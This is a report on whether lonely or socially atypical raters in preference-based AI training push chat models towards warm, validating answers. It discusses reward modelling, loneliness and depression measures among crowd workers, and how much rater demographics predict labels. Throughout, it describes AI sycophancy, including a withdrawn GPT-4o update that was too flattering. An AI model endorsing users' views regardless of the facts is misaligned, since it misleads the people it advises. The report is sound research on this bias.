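# Lonely and socially atypical raters as a possible source of bias in preference-based AI training

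## The hypothesis and how preference training works

Developers of chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, train them partly on human choices. A person reads two answers to the same message and marks the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to produce answers of that kind. This report uses "rater" for anyone whose judgments are used in training, including paid workers and users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The hypothesis is that if raters are lonelier or more isolated than the model's users, their choices may teach it to sound warmer and more validating than it should. No known study has measured raters' loneliness alongside their choices, although researchers have examined several parts of the hypothesis separately.

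Suppose a man tells a chat model that a close friend cancelled dinner for the third time, that he sent her a message calling her selfish, and that she has not replied since. He asks whether he went too far. One answer tells him that this must hurt, that he has been patient for months and that anyone would have written the same. Another tells him that three cancellations would annoy most people, but that "selfish" was a harsh word to use before he knew her reasons, and that he could apologise for it. Both answers are friendly, but only the first takes his side. The rater who chooses between them helps to decide how the model will answer the next person who has fallen out with a friend, so it matters who the raters are.

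### From a choice to a trained model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a chat model already fine-tuned on example answers. They collect raters' choices, fit a scoring model to those choices, and then train the chat model to score well.

A preference label records which of two answers a rater chose. Developers ask people to judge answers because judging between two is far easier than writing a good one, as Lambert explains in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on this kind of training. Choices also give developers something to train on where no answer is correct, such as when raters decide which of two tones is kinder. Some interfaces let raters grade the strength of a preference, and the one for early Claude models had an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. Almost every developer reduces the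 grade to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so a slight preference for a validating answer counts as much as a strong one.

Developers next fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and the sigmoid function turns the gap between them into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting means adjusting the reward model until the formula gives the choices in the data as high a probability as possible. Only the gap affects the probability, so adding ten to both scores changes nothing. Equal scores give a probability of 0.50. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) calculate in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that if the probability of choosing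 one answer rises from 0.50 to 0.53, the fitted gap rises from zero to about 0.12. In the quarrel example, three more raters in every hundred choosing the validating answer would produce this change.

A preference label records which answer a rater chose, but not why. Some raters may choose the validating answer because they think it is better advice and others because they find it comforting, but the reward model receives the same data either way. As Lambert points out, the score compresses helpfulness, honesty, tone and length into one number, along with the rater's own psychology and culture. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conclude in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that because the reward model learns to reflect what raters prefer, a systematic bias in its scores comes from the people who gave the feedback.

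In the last step, the chat model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. The reward model thus applies whatever it learned from raters' past choices to new answers that no rater has to read.

Some developers skip parts of this procedure. Direct preference methods, such as the well-known direct preference optimization (DPO), adjust the chat model on the preference labels without a separate reward model. Other methods learn from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer, which Lambert describes as a single-bit label. The hypothesis applies to both because they still learn from human judgments. With thumbs ratings, however, the rater is the user, who may be the man who sent the angry message, rather than a paid worker reading about a stranger's quarrel.

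### Loneliness, social isolation and the social baseline

Loneliness and social isolation are different conditions, and the hypothesis could hold for one but not the other. The World Health Organization's news release *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025) describes loneliness as the painful feeling that comes from a gap between the social connections a person wants and those they have. Social isolation is an objective lack of connections. According to the release, loneliness affects one in six people worldwide.

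Loneliness and social isolation overlap less than everyday speech suggests. In *Examining social isolation and loneliness in combination in relation to social support*, Menec, Newall and colleagues (2020) found that, among about 30,000 Canadians aged 45 to 85, 15.6% were isolated but not lonely, 6.7% were lonely but not isolated, and 3.0% were both. Roughly seven in ten of the lonely people were not isolated. These shares depend on the cut-offs and on a single question about loneliness in the past week, but older British research cited in the paper found similar proportions.

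Lonely participants were also more likely to want more social activity. About two thirds of them did, whether or not they were isolated, compared with about half of those who were isolated but not lonely and a similar share of those who were neither. If an unmet wish for company makes comforting answers attractive, then loneliness is the condition to look for in raters, and counting their social contacts would miss most of the lonely ones. Menec and colleagues did not study reactions to AI answers, so this link between wanting company and preferring comforting answers is an assumption.

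Researchers commonly measure loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale. *An exploratory psychometric network analysis of loneliness scales* describes Version 3 as having 20 items, such as "How often do you feel that you lack companionship?" Respondents answer each item from 1 (never) to 4 (often), and the score is the sum of the answers, with nine items reverse-scored. A shorter form has three items, which the Japanese survey *Differences in Loneliness and Social Isolation among Community-Dwelling Older Adults* gives as lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated from others. The last item measures a feeling rather than actual isolation, so a person with daily visitors can still answer "always". The short form matches the full scale fairly closely. *Psychometric evaluation of the Perceived Stress Scale (PSS-10) in Ecuadorian adults*, which used the short form, cites a correlation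 of 0.82 between the two.

Researchers often measure social isolation with the six-item Lubben Social Network Scale. One item asks "How many relatives do you see or hear from at least once a month?", with answers from none (0 points) to nine or more (5 points). PhenX Toolkit's *Social Support* (2016), an entry in a catalogue of research measures, gives a range of 0 to 30 and treats a score below 12 as social isolation. The scale has two drawbacks for a study of raters. It was designed for people aged 65 and over, and it mixes counts of contacts with opinions about them, since four of the six items ask whether the respondent could confide in relatives and friends or call on them for help. *Trajectories of loneliness and objective social isolation*, a study of people using mental health services, kept only the two counting items to avoid this mixing.

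A person's social baseline is the amount of warmth and support they are used to receiving from others. The term comes from a broader psychological theory, described in *Social Baseline Theory* (2015), which holds that the human brain expects to have other people to share risk and effort with, and that thinking and acting take more effort without them. In *Cognitive Processes Unfold in a Social Context* (2020), Gross and Medina-DeVilliers argue that each person has their own baseline, which early caregivers and later relationships help to set.

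The theory does not establish whether a rater with a low baseline will find an ordinarily kind answer unusually welcome. Gross and Medina-DeVilliers also report that people with an insecure attachment style, which develops when caregivers do not meet a child's needs, are less likely to seek support or to see it as positive when they receive it. A rater with this attachment style might distrust a comforting answer. Neither the UCLA scale nor the Lubben scale measures a social baseline directly, so a study that used only those two would leave this version of the hypothesis largely untested.

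*All the Lonely People*, a review of research on work and loneliness, notes that loneliness can be a passing state or a lasting disposition. A rater trait is a lasting characteristic of a rater, and a rater state is a passing condition such as fatigue or distress. Loneliness that lasts for years could affect every label a rater produces, while two weeks of homesickness could affect only the labels from those weeks.

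### Warmth, validation and sycophancy

An answer that people call "supportive" may show warmth, validation or sycophancy. Warmth is a friendly, caring or emotionally expressive style, whatever the content. "I'm sorry, it is horrible when a friend goes quiet" is warm but takes no side in the quarrel. Validation means telling the user that their feelings, actions or views are justified. "You had reason to be annoyed" validates a feeling, and "you were right to send that message" validates an action. Sycophancy is agreement or flattery in place of truth or sound judgment, such as telling the man that he did nothing wrong when his own account suggests otherwise.

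An answer's wording alone does not show whether it is sycophantic. If the friend had been inventing excuses to make fun of him, "you were right to be angry" would be a fair verdict. Shapira and colleagues therefore score how strongly an answer endorses the user's stance, whether or not the stance is true, and define a model's sycophancy as its average score on messages where the stance is false. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes sycophantic agreement, where a model echoes a claim that contradicts the answer it would otherwise give, from sycophantic praise, where it flatters the user directly. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) points out that many outward forms of sycophancy resemble politeness and empathy, which people want from a chat model.

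An experiment by Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, shows how easy it is to confuse these properties when measuring them. They had a language model write two replies to each of 50 requests for advice. Both replies had the same warm opening sentence and the same reasoning, but different conclusions. One gave the verdict the facts supported, and the other endorsed the user regardless. In one case, new parents had barred the grandparents from holding a newborn because the grandparents refused flu shots, yet gave priority to relatives who had only tried to get vaccinated. The warranted reply called protecting the baby reasonable and the ranking of relatives a mistake. The endorsing reply called the user an incredible parent and the grandparents selfish.

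The validation measure from ELEPHANT, an earlier sycophancy benchmark, flagged all 50 warranted replies and 48 of the endorsing ones, because it responds to any acknowledgement of the user's feelings. An automated judge that scored sycophancy separately flagged none of the warranted replies and 48 of the endorsing ones. Pulipaka and colleagues then tested 200 replies that left out all sympathy. Few of these were sycophantic, but 56.5% failed a separate test of whether the reply suitably acknowledged what the user had shared. To distinguish a preference for kindness from a preference for flattery, a study of raters therefore needs pairs in which warmth and endorsement vary independently.

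People do not always rate the most validating answer highest. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) showed about 1,000 participants conflict stories with AI answers at five levels: critical, neutral, mildly affirmative, sycophantic and "hyper-sycophantic". Trust and perceived competence were highest for neutral or mildly affirmative answers and fell as the flattery increased. Perceived warmth mostly followed a similar pattern, peaking at the mildly affirmative level, but for personal relationship conflicts, such as a quarrel with a friend, it rose again at the most flattering level.

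Participants rated single answers, and the study did not compare lonely participants with others. Even so, it makes the hypothesis more specific. If lonelier raters do choose differently, personal conflicts are a natural place to look for the difference, and those raters would have to value the extra warmth more than they mind the loss of trust.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that such training also makes models more sycophantic. This suggests that raters who rewarded only a kind tone could still push a model towards telling people what they want to hear.

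### Four links, each of which can fail

The rater pool is all the raters who contribute to one training dataset, and the target population is the people whose preferences the training is meant to represent. The hypothesis consists of four claims.

1. The rater pool differs from the target population in loneliness, social isolation or social baseline. This fails if raters are about as lonely as the people the model serves. If they are less lonely, any bias may run the other way.
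2. The difference changes choices. Lonelier raters would need a higher warmth weight, meaning that their choice between two answers depends more strongly on which is warmer. Wanting company does not guarantee this, and detailed instructions may leave little room for personal taste. Lambert lists it as an open question whether raters follow their instructions or their own values.
3. The changed choices survive aggregation and training. The lonelier raters may be too few to move the totals, or other raters may lean the opposite way and cancel them out.
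4. The result is large enough to matter beside other causes of warmth. A developer may want a warm model and design one deliberately, and raters who are not lonely may like validating answers too.

Each claim needs its own evidence. A survey could find that raters are lonelier than users without measuring how loneliness affects their choices, and a laboratory study could find that lonely people prefer validating answers even if they are not overrepresented among real raters. The closest published proposal, by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, concerns the strain of annotation work rather than loneliness, and it also leaves the size of the effect in real systems to be measured.

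A rater pool is "atypical" here if it differs from the target population, meaning the people the model is intended to serve. The term implies no defect in the raters. A lonely person's judgment of the two answers to the quarrel is as genuine as anyone else's, and since loneliness affects one person in six, a pool without lonely raters would be atypical of the general public. A pool in which a third of raters are lonely would over-represent lonely people if the target is the general public, but could match the users of a companionship app. Developers therefore have to name the target population before anyone can say whether a pool is biased, and for a general-purpose assistant that choice is open to dispute.

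## Who the raters are and whether they are lonelier than other people

Raters are mainly workers on crowd platforms, contractors hired through outside companies, and users who rate answers inside a product. The evidence on mental health is best for crowd workers. American crowd workers report more depression than the general public, but direct loneliness scores give little sign that people on these platforms are much lonelier than others. Nearly all of these data come from people answering surveys, not from people rating AI answers, so they describe the pools from which developers can recruit, and the raters themselves may differ.

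### Where raters come from

Crowd platforms are websites where people do short tasks for small payments. Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) serves both companies and researchers, and Anthropic used MTurk workers for some of the preference labels behind its early assistant models in 2022. Prolific, founded in 2014, specialises in recruiting research participants. Anyone who posts a task can limit it to workers with a good record. For example, Di Matteo, Fotinos and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Screening for Social Anxiety, Generalized Anxiety, and Depression*, accepted only Prolific members who had taken part in at least 20 studies and successfully completed at least 95% of them. Such rules select for diligence and experience, and lonely workers can meet them as easily as anyone else.

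Contractors work for longer periods and usually face more demanding entry tests. OpenAI reported in 2022 that it had hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Applicants had to recognise sensitive text and rank answers much as OpenAI's researchers did, but the test did not cover mood or social life.

A team that small can be atypical by chance. If one person in six is lonely, as the World Health Organization estimates, a random group of 40 people would include about 7 lonely people on average, but usually anywhere from 3 to 11. A developer could recruit without bias and still end up with a team in which more than a quarter of the raters are lonely, or fewer than a tenth, so the average for a whole platform is a poor guide to a team of this size.

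Developers do not recruit the users who rate answers, so they cannot test these raters beforehand. The users who rate answers may also differ from the many who never do. OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in an update to GPT-4o. It soon withdrew the update because the model had become too flattering.

### Depression among crowd workers

In *The Turker Blues*, Ophir, Sisso and colleagues (2019) gave the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, to two samples of US-based MTurk workers, 2,692 between May and July 2018 and 2,354 that October. The questionnaire asks how often in the past two weeks a person has had each of nine symptoms, with answers from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). A person screens positive for major depression by answering 2 or 3 for at least five symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest. In the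 first sample, 18.5% screened positive.

Some of these people were not reading the questions. Ophir and colleagues looked for workers who missed questions with only one sensible answer, finished faster than people can read, or gave long strings of identical answers. They also flagged internet addresses that pointed to fake or foreign accounts. Of the 1,848 workers who passed every check, 12.9% screened positive, compared with 38.6% of those with suspicious addresses. Careless answers raise the rate because most people have few symptoms and would score near zero if they answered honestly, while random answers tend to produce scores near the middle of the scale. A person who chose every answer at random would screen positive about 44% of the time.

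The inattentive workers were probably not much more depressed than the rest. In the second sample, 55.1% of them screened positive for depression, compared with 11.0% of attentive workers, but the share taking psychiatric medication did not differ significantly by level of attentiveness. Removing inattentive raters should therefore give a developer cleaner labels, but it may not lower the share of depressed people in the pool.

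Even after cleaning their data, Ophir and colleagues put depression on MTurk at 1.6 to 3.6 times general population estimates. The range is wide because they used two benchmarks, a yearly rate of about 7% from clinical interviews and a rate of 3.6% from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, a representative US government survey that includes the same questionnaire. The second comparison is fairer, and by that benchmark the attentive workers in the October sample were about three times as likely to screen positive. They were also about twice as likely to report taking antidepressants or mood stabilisers (15.5% against 7.1%), a measure that depends less on how people describe their feelings.

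Differences in the make-up of the two samples accounted for 42.7% of the gap. Age, income, education, work status and gender together contributed only about 4 of those percentage points, partly because the workers' higher education counteracted their youth. Most of the rest came from sleep, exercise and hours spent sitting. Workers sat for 8.1 hours a day on average, compared with 6.2 in the national survey, and were more than twice as likely to sleep between five and six and a half hours a night. Poor sleep can result from depression as well as cause it, so these figures do not show that the differences caused the gap.

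The 42.7% also depends on how the gap is measured. Ophir and colleagues calculated how much less a person's sample adds to a statistical model's predictions once the model includes other facts about that person. The gap does not shrink when measured by odds ratios. MTurk workers had 3.3 times the odds of major depression before any adjustment and 3.9 times the odds after all adjustments. Odds ratios can rise merely because a model has more predictors, so differences in composition may still explain part of the gap. But the results suggest that if a developer matched crowd workers to the public on age, income and education, the workers would still be more depressed than the public.

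Ophir and colleagues offer three explanations for the rest of the gap and call all of them speculative. Working from home without meeting anyone may attract people who are already depressed or socially anxious. The work may itself make people depressed. Or part of the gap may not be real, because interviewers carried out the national survey face to face, and people may admit to more symptoms on an anonymous web form.

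### Why the studies disagree

Other studies of depression among MTurk workers have found anything from no gap with the general population to a large one. Of the studies that Ophir and colleagues review, one by Shapiro and colleagues (2013) found that clinical depression was about as common on MTurk as in the general population. Arditte and colleagues (2016) found a large difference. McCredie and Morey (2018) found moderately higher depression scores among workers, and Walters and colleagues (2018) found that workers under 50 were two to three times as likely to screen positive for depression as participants in the national health survey.

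Data cleaning explains some of this. Shapiro's team removed 15.6% of their sample, Walters's team removed 7%, and McCredie and Morey removed nobody. Arditte's team does not fit the pattern, since they removed the most people (17.3%) and still found the largest gap. However, they compared workers with a non-clinical sample rather than the whole population, which may have made the workers look worse. The platform was also changing, and the share of suspicious accounts rose from 8.8% to 26.1% between the two samples in *The Turker Blues*, which were only months apart.

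The choice of questionnaire also affects the measured rate of depression. Di Matteo and colleagues used an eight-item version of the depression questionnaire with a cut-off that, in earlier research, correctly identified 88% of people with major depression and correctly ruled it out in 88% of those without it. If 7% of a population is depressed, about 17% would screen positive, because the questionnaire would flag most of the depressed people and also 12% of everyone else. A platform whose members were depressed at the same rate as the public would then appear to have more than twice the public's diagnosed rate. Avoiding this error requires using the same questionnaire for both groups.

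Di Matteo and colleagues wanted to predict anxiety and depression from phone data, not to compare Prolific users with the Canadian public, and their sample cannot settle that comparison. The final analysis included 84 participants, so a screening rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. All of them owned Android phones and had agreed to let an app sample nearby sound and track their location for two weeks. These requirements may have put off more private or anxious people.

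None of these studies shows that crowd workers are lonely. Loneliness is a known risk factor for depression, but people with close families can be depressed, and many lonely people are not. Social anxiety is also a poor measure of loneliness. Ophir and colleagues cite research in which about half of MTurk workers had clinical levels of social anxiety, against 7% to 8% of the population, though they suspect that careless answers inflated the finding. Even an accurate figure would not show how many workers are lonely, because some socially anxious people long for company while others are content to avoid it and so are not lonely in the sense the hypothesis requires.

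### What the work is like

Ophir and colleagues suggest that MTurk work could make people lonelier or more depressed because it usually involves no contact with other people and workers seldom learn what their work was for. They did not test either idea. Many crowd workers also have other jobs. Nearly half of the attentive workers in the October sample had worked 40 to 59 hours in the previous week, compared with under a third of the national sample. Some raters may spend all day alone at a screen, but others may do a short task in the evening after an office job.

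The best-known complaints about data work concern disturbing material. In 2023, Kenyan workers at Sama, an outsourcing company, told *Time* magazine that they had suffered lasting distress after reading descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and self-harm. They were labelling passages to train a toxic-text filter for OpenAI, whereas preference raters choose the better of two answers. Preference raters may see similar material if they compare replies to dangerous requests, but not if they compare replies about everyday topics. Evidence from content labelling is therefore a reason to ask preference raters about distress, but it doesn't show whether they experience it.

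### Direct loneliness scores

Several researchers have given loneliness scales to people on crowd platforms, usually for other purposes. Ophir and colleagues, for example, gave their first sample a short form of the UCLA Loneliness Scale to check that depression scores were related to loneliness as expected. They did not compare the workers' loneliness with the public's.

*Predictors of Loneliness by Age Decade* (Nguyen, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports a spring 2019 survey of 2,892 MTurk workers aged 20 to 69, not counting 439 people removed for implausible answers. It used a four-item form of the UCLA scale, scored from 4 to 16. Average scores were highest among workers in their twenties, at 9.2, and lowest among those in their sixties, at 8.1. Random answers would average 10, so careless workers would raise these averages too, though by much less than they raise depression rates. At every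 age, workers were lonelier if they had no partner, slept badly or had a smaller social network. Determining whether MTurk workers are unusually lonely would require scores from the general public on the same four questions.

A better comparison is possible for Prolific. *Are we measuring loneliness in the same way in men and women* (Pollet, Thompson and colleagues, 2022) gave the full 20-item scale to 492 British Prolific members, selected to match the nation in age and gender. They averaged 2.26 per question, or about 45 on the scale's range of 20 to 80. A 2018 online survey of 20,096 US adults, weighted to census figures, found an average of 44.0. The difference is about a tenth of the British sample's standard deviation. The true difference may be smaller, because the top answer was "often" in the British sample and "always" in the American one, and people choose "often" more readily.

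Pollet and colleagues also tested 290 Prolific members aged 65 and over, this time with "always" as the top answer. They averaged about 40.4, compared with 40.0 for Americans of that age in the 2018 survey.

| Sample | Scale | Average score | Average per question (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US MTurk workers, by decade of age (Nguyen and colleagues) | 4 items | 8.1 to 9.2 | 2.0 to 2.3 |
| UK Prolific members, all ages (Pollet and colleagues) | 20 items | 45.2 | 2.26 |
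| US adults, 2018 survey | 20 items | 44.0 | 2.20 |
| UK Prolific members, 65 and over (Pollet and colleagues) | 20 items | 40.4 | 2.02 |
| US adults, 65 and over, 2018 survey | 20 items | 40.0 | 2.00 |

The MTurk row should not be ranked with the others, because short forms keep only some of the questions, and people agree more readily with some questions than with others. Among the British adults, "No one really knows me well" averaged 2.64, while "There is no one I can turn to" averaged 2.17. A short form that kept the first question and dropped the second would make the same people look lonelier.

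The comparison between Prolific and the US survey also has weaknesses. The two samples come from different countries. The US survey also recruited from an online panel, so if people who join such panels are lonelier than those who do not, both figures would be too high and comparing them would not reveal it. Recruitment methods can matter a lot. Layden, Cacioppo and Cacioppo (2018), in *Loneliness predicts a preference for larger interpersonal distance within intimate space*, sent a nine-item version of the loneliness scale to people in one author's e-mail network, and the average was only 1.73 per question, low enough that almost any crowd platform would seem lonely by comparison.

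Pollet and colleagues also chose their main sample to match the British public in age, which a developer may not do. Two thirds of the attentive MTurk workers in the October sample of *The Turker Blues* were under 40. In the 2018 US survey, people aged 18 to 25 had an average loneliness score of 47.9, nearly eight points higher than people aged 65 and over. Applying that survey's age averages to the MTurk workers gives a rough estimate of 45, about one point above the national figure. A pool this young would therefore be slightly lonelier than the public because of age alone, and a developer could correct for that using raters' ages, without asking them about loneliness.

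These averages are safer to compare than percentages of "lonely" people, which depend heavily on where researchers set the cutoff for loneliness. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about a third of people in industrialised countries are lonely, twice the World Health Organization's figure. If a quarter of a rater pool were lonely, the pool would be lonelier than the public by the World Health Organization's figure but less lonely by the estimate cited in the paper.

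### Users who rate answers

With thumbs ratings, the relevant comparison is between users who rate a lot and users in general. Lonely people could be overrepresented if they use chat models more or rate a larger share of the answers they read.

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend were lonelier. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. The Gallup researchers say their data cannot show whether loneliness leads young people to AI, whether AI companionship changes their social lives, or whether something else explains the link.

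Fang and colleagues, a team from MIT and OpenAI, recruited participants through CloudResearch, another online platform, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Of 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 finished. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. At the start, participants averaged 2.22 out of 4 on the eight-item UCLA loneliness scale. They were not especially isolated either. Their average on the Lubben scale, where low scores indicate social isolation, works out at about 19 out of 30, well above the cut-off.

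Participants who spent more time with the chatbot finished the four weeks lonelier than others who had started equally lonely. The difference was small. Each standard deviation of daily use was associated with an increase of about 0.03 points on the four-point scale, while starting scores had a standard deviation of 0.77. This doesn't show that the extra time made people lonelier. The researchers set only a minimum chat time, so someone whose month was going badly may have chosen to talk to the chatbot more.

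The evidence on conversation topics is firmer because the trial assigned them at random. Among participants with similar usage times, those assigned personal topics ended up about 0.03 points lonelier than those assigned open-ended ones. This effect is also small, and because the topic influenced how long people chatted, adjusting for time weakens the benefit of randomisation. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole trial, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain the fall.

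The trial is less informative about companion apps, since 71.5% of participants had never used one. Participants with more experience of these apps became more emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and used it more compulsively. Fang and colleagues report no link between experience with companion apps and loneliness.

For a single round of training, it hardly matters whether lonely people use chat models more or heavy use makes people lonelier, because either way the rater is lonely when giving the rating. It matters more over several rounds, because if heavy use increases loneliness, a model that encourages heavy use could help create the lonely raters whose feedback trains its successor. In their trial, Fang and colleagues found effects too small to make this likely within a month, and they did not follow anyone for longer.

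Heavier use does not necessarily produce more ratings. Let L be the share of users who are lonely, and k the number of ratings an average lonely user gives for each one that another user gives. Then

share of ratings from lonely users = kL / (kL + 1 − L)

If one user in six is lonely and lonely users each give as many ratings as other users, they supply one sixth of the ratings. If they each give twice as many, they supply 29%. If they each give half as many, perhaps because people absorbed in a personal conversation rarely stop to rate it, they supply only 9%. The trial tracked minutes, messages and survey answers, and the Gallup survey asked about use and friendship, so neither shows how often lonely users give ratings compared with other users. A developer's own records show how many ratings each account gives, but not how lonely its owner is.

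Whether a high k is a bias depends on the target population. If a developer wants to represent its users equally, lonely people who rate twice as often are overrepresented. If it wants to represent conversations, and lonely people also have twice as many of them, their 29% share is correct.

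## How much a rater's personal characteristics affect their labels

Lonely raters can bias the labels only if loneliness affects their choices. Researchers have tested many other characteristics, and most of the evidence suggests that age, gender and education poorly predict how a particular person will label a text. Raters differ from one another in lasting ways, but they also often contradict themselves, which limits how much any characteristic can explain.

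### Why raters disagree

Some disagreement is carelessness. A rater who clicks without reading will differ from attentive colleagues at random.

Other disagreement comes from ambiguity in the item or the instructions. In *Position*, a paper arguing that many labels do not reflect genuine preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each will answer consistently, so asking them again would not reveal the misunderstanding. If lonely raters chose comforting answers only because they read "helpful" as "emotionally supportive", clearer instructions could remove the difference without changing who does the rating.

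Raters also change their minds. On Monday a rater may choose the validating answer to the man who quarrelled with his friend, and on Thursday choose the more critical one, because a different consideration came to mind first.

Finally, raters can differ in stable ways, so that one reliably prefers comfort and another blunt advice. If loneliness is a lasting trait, the hypothesis depends on such differences. Averaging can hide them, as the invented scores below show. Three raters score four pairs of answers from 1 (the blunter answer is much better) to 7 (the validating answer is much better), with 4 as a tie.

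| Rater | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Rater's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Chloe | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Average for the pair | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The right-hand column shows that Ana leans towards validation and Chloe leans against it. The bottom row shows only two ties and two mild preferences. Shuffling the three scores within each column would leave the bottom row unchanged but make a stable difference between people look like chance. A developer can tell these cases apart by storing a rater identifier with each label, but not from the averages alone.

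The result also depends on who is in the pool. If a second rater with Ana's tastes replaced Chloe, the average for pair 3 would rise from 3 to 4.3, and the pool would then prefer the validating answer.

### From offensive posts to chat answers

Early research on rater characteristics studied simpler labels than preferences between chat answers. In two online studies of offensive language, *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap et al., 2021) found that conservative raters and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic, but more likely to rate posts written in African American English as toxic.

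*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) examined four language tasks, including judging politeness, and found that raters' backgrounds influenced their labels in all four. Its dataset, POPQUORN, has 45,000 labels from 1,484 people. According to *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024), the dataset includes each rater's gender, race, age, occupation and education.

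For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from many countries to talk to chat models and score the answers. They linked every score to a detailed profile of the person who gave it.

### How much demographics explain

Two groups can differ on average even when group membership barely helps predict what one person will choose. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets in which 2,614 American raters had given 147,297 labels for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment or the safety of AI conversations. They then trained a language model to predict each person's label from the text alone, from the text plus the rater's age, gender, race and education, or from the text plus the rater's ID number.

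When the model had already seen other labels from the same rater, demographics improved its predictions a little, and the rater's identifying number improved them much more. Using both was no better than using the number alone. For raters the model had never seen, demographics made almost no difference.

Orlikowski and colleagues also found out why demographics had helped at all. If only one rater in the data is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her, and the model can learn her individual labeling habits from it. The gains were largest for raters with a unique profile, and there was no consistent gain for raters who shared a profile with many others.

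A model can fail to find a pattern that exists. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that made better use of demographics by using different sub-networks for raters from different groups. It did best on datasets where raters disagreed a lot. However, its input also identified each rater, and in four of the five datasets at least 85% of raters overlapped between the training and test data, so its results may partly reflect what it learned about individual raters. The best evidence that demographics helped comes from the fifth dataset, on toxic comments, where the overlap was only 40% and the model still outperformed the models it was compared with for every demographic group.

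Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, compared groups of raters on advice rather than offensive language. They wrote up results from 2,262 short dilemmas, each with one action that showed a trait (empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness or impulsiveness) and one that went against it. Ten raters chose the action they thought was better in each dilemma. This produced about 23,000 judgments from 550 raters, mostly in the United States and England.

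The rates at which men and women chose the trait-showing action differed by no more than two percentage points on any of the four traits. Nationality also mattered little. On emotion regulation, for example, English raters chose the trait-showing action 50% of the time and Americans 46%. The largest age gap was on empathy, where raters aged 18 to 34 chose the empathetic action 47% of the time and the older groups 41% or 42%.

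This gap does not clearly support the hypothesis, even though young adults were also the loneliest age group in the surveys of crowd workers and the American public. An empathetic action in these dilemmas often means considering the other person's side. In the quarrel example, it could mean asking the man to think about his friend's reasons, which is the opposite of validating him. Taubenfeld and colleagues also did not measure the raters' own empathy or loneliness.

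### Do groups differ in their taste for warmth?

In *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 7,960 PRISM conversations from 1,394 people. An automated classifier estimated how likely each answer was to show qualities such as compassion, defined as concern, empathy or support for someone's feelings. Compassionate answers scored somewhat higher on average, but the coefficient for reasoning and nuance was about seven times as large as the one for compassion (1.217 against 0.176).

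The preference for compassion was roughly constant across age, gender and ethnicity. Kyrychenko and colleagues compared only broad groups, such as people under and over 45, and set a strict threshold for calling a difference real, so they could have missed small differences. People who thought it important for AI to reflect their values gave more credit to answers that showed curiosity and less to answers with careful reasoning. Comparing raters only by demographic group can therefore miss the effects of their attitudes on scores.

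Training and expertise seem to change the strength of raters' preferences more than their direction. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used the MultiPref dataset, which has five labels for each of 10,000 pairs of answers: two from experts, two from non-experts and one from the AI model GPT-4 Turbo. Each human rater labelled only some of the pairs. A separate AI model marked which answer in each pair showed more of a given quality, such as length or formality. The paper then measured how closely each group's choices followed these marks, on a scale from −1 (the group always avoids the quality) to 1 (it always favours it).

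All the groups favoured longer answers. The two sets of expert labels scored 0.30 and 0.32 for length, both non-expert sets 0.37, and GPT-4 Turbo 0.38. The groups differed by similarly small amounts in how much they favoured structured formatting and formal language. The toolkit also measures enthusiasm and compliments to the user, but neither was among the five qualities on which the groups differed most, so the gap on either was at most about 0.06. But each set of human labels combined the judgements of many people, so a few raters with an unusual taste for warmth could have gone unnoticed.

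Some group differences in PRISM are larger. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often nine existing reward models agreed with the choices of different groups. The gap between the religious groups with the highest and lowest agreement ranged from 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the reward model. For gender, the gap was 1 to 6 points. Comparing the two most extreme groups exaggerates differences when some groups are small, and lower agreement does not show what those people preferred instead.

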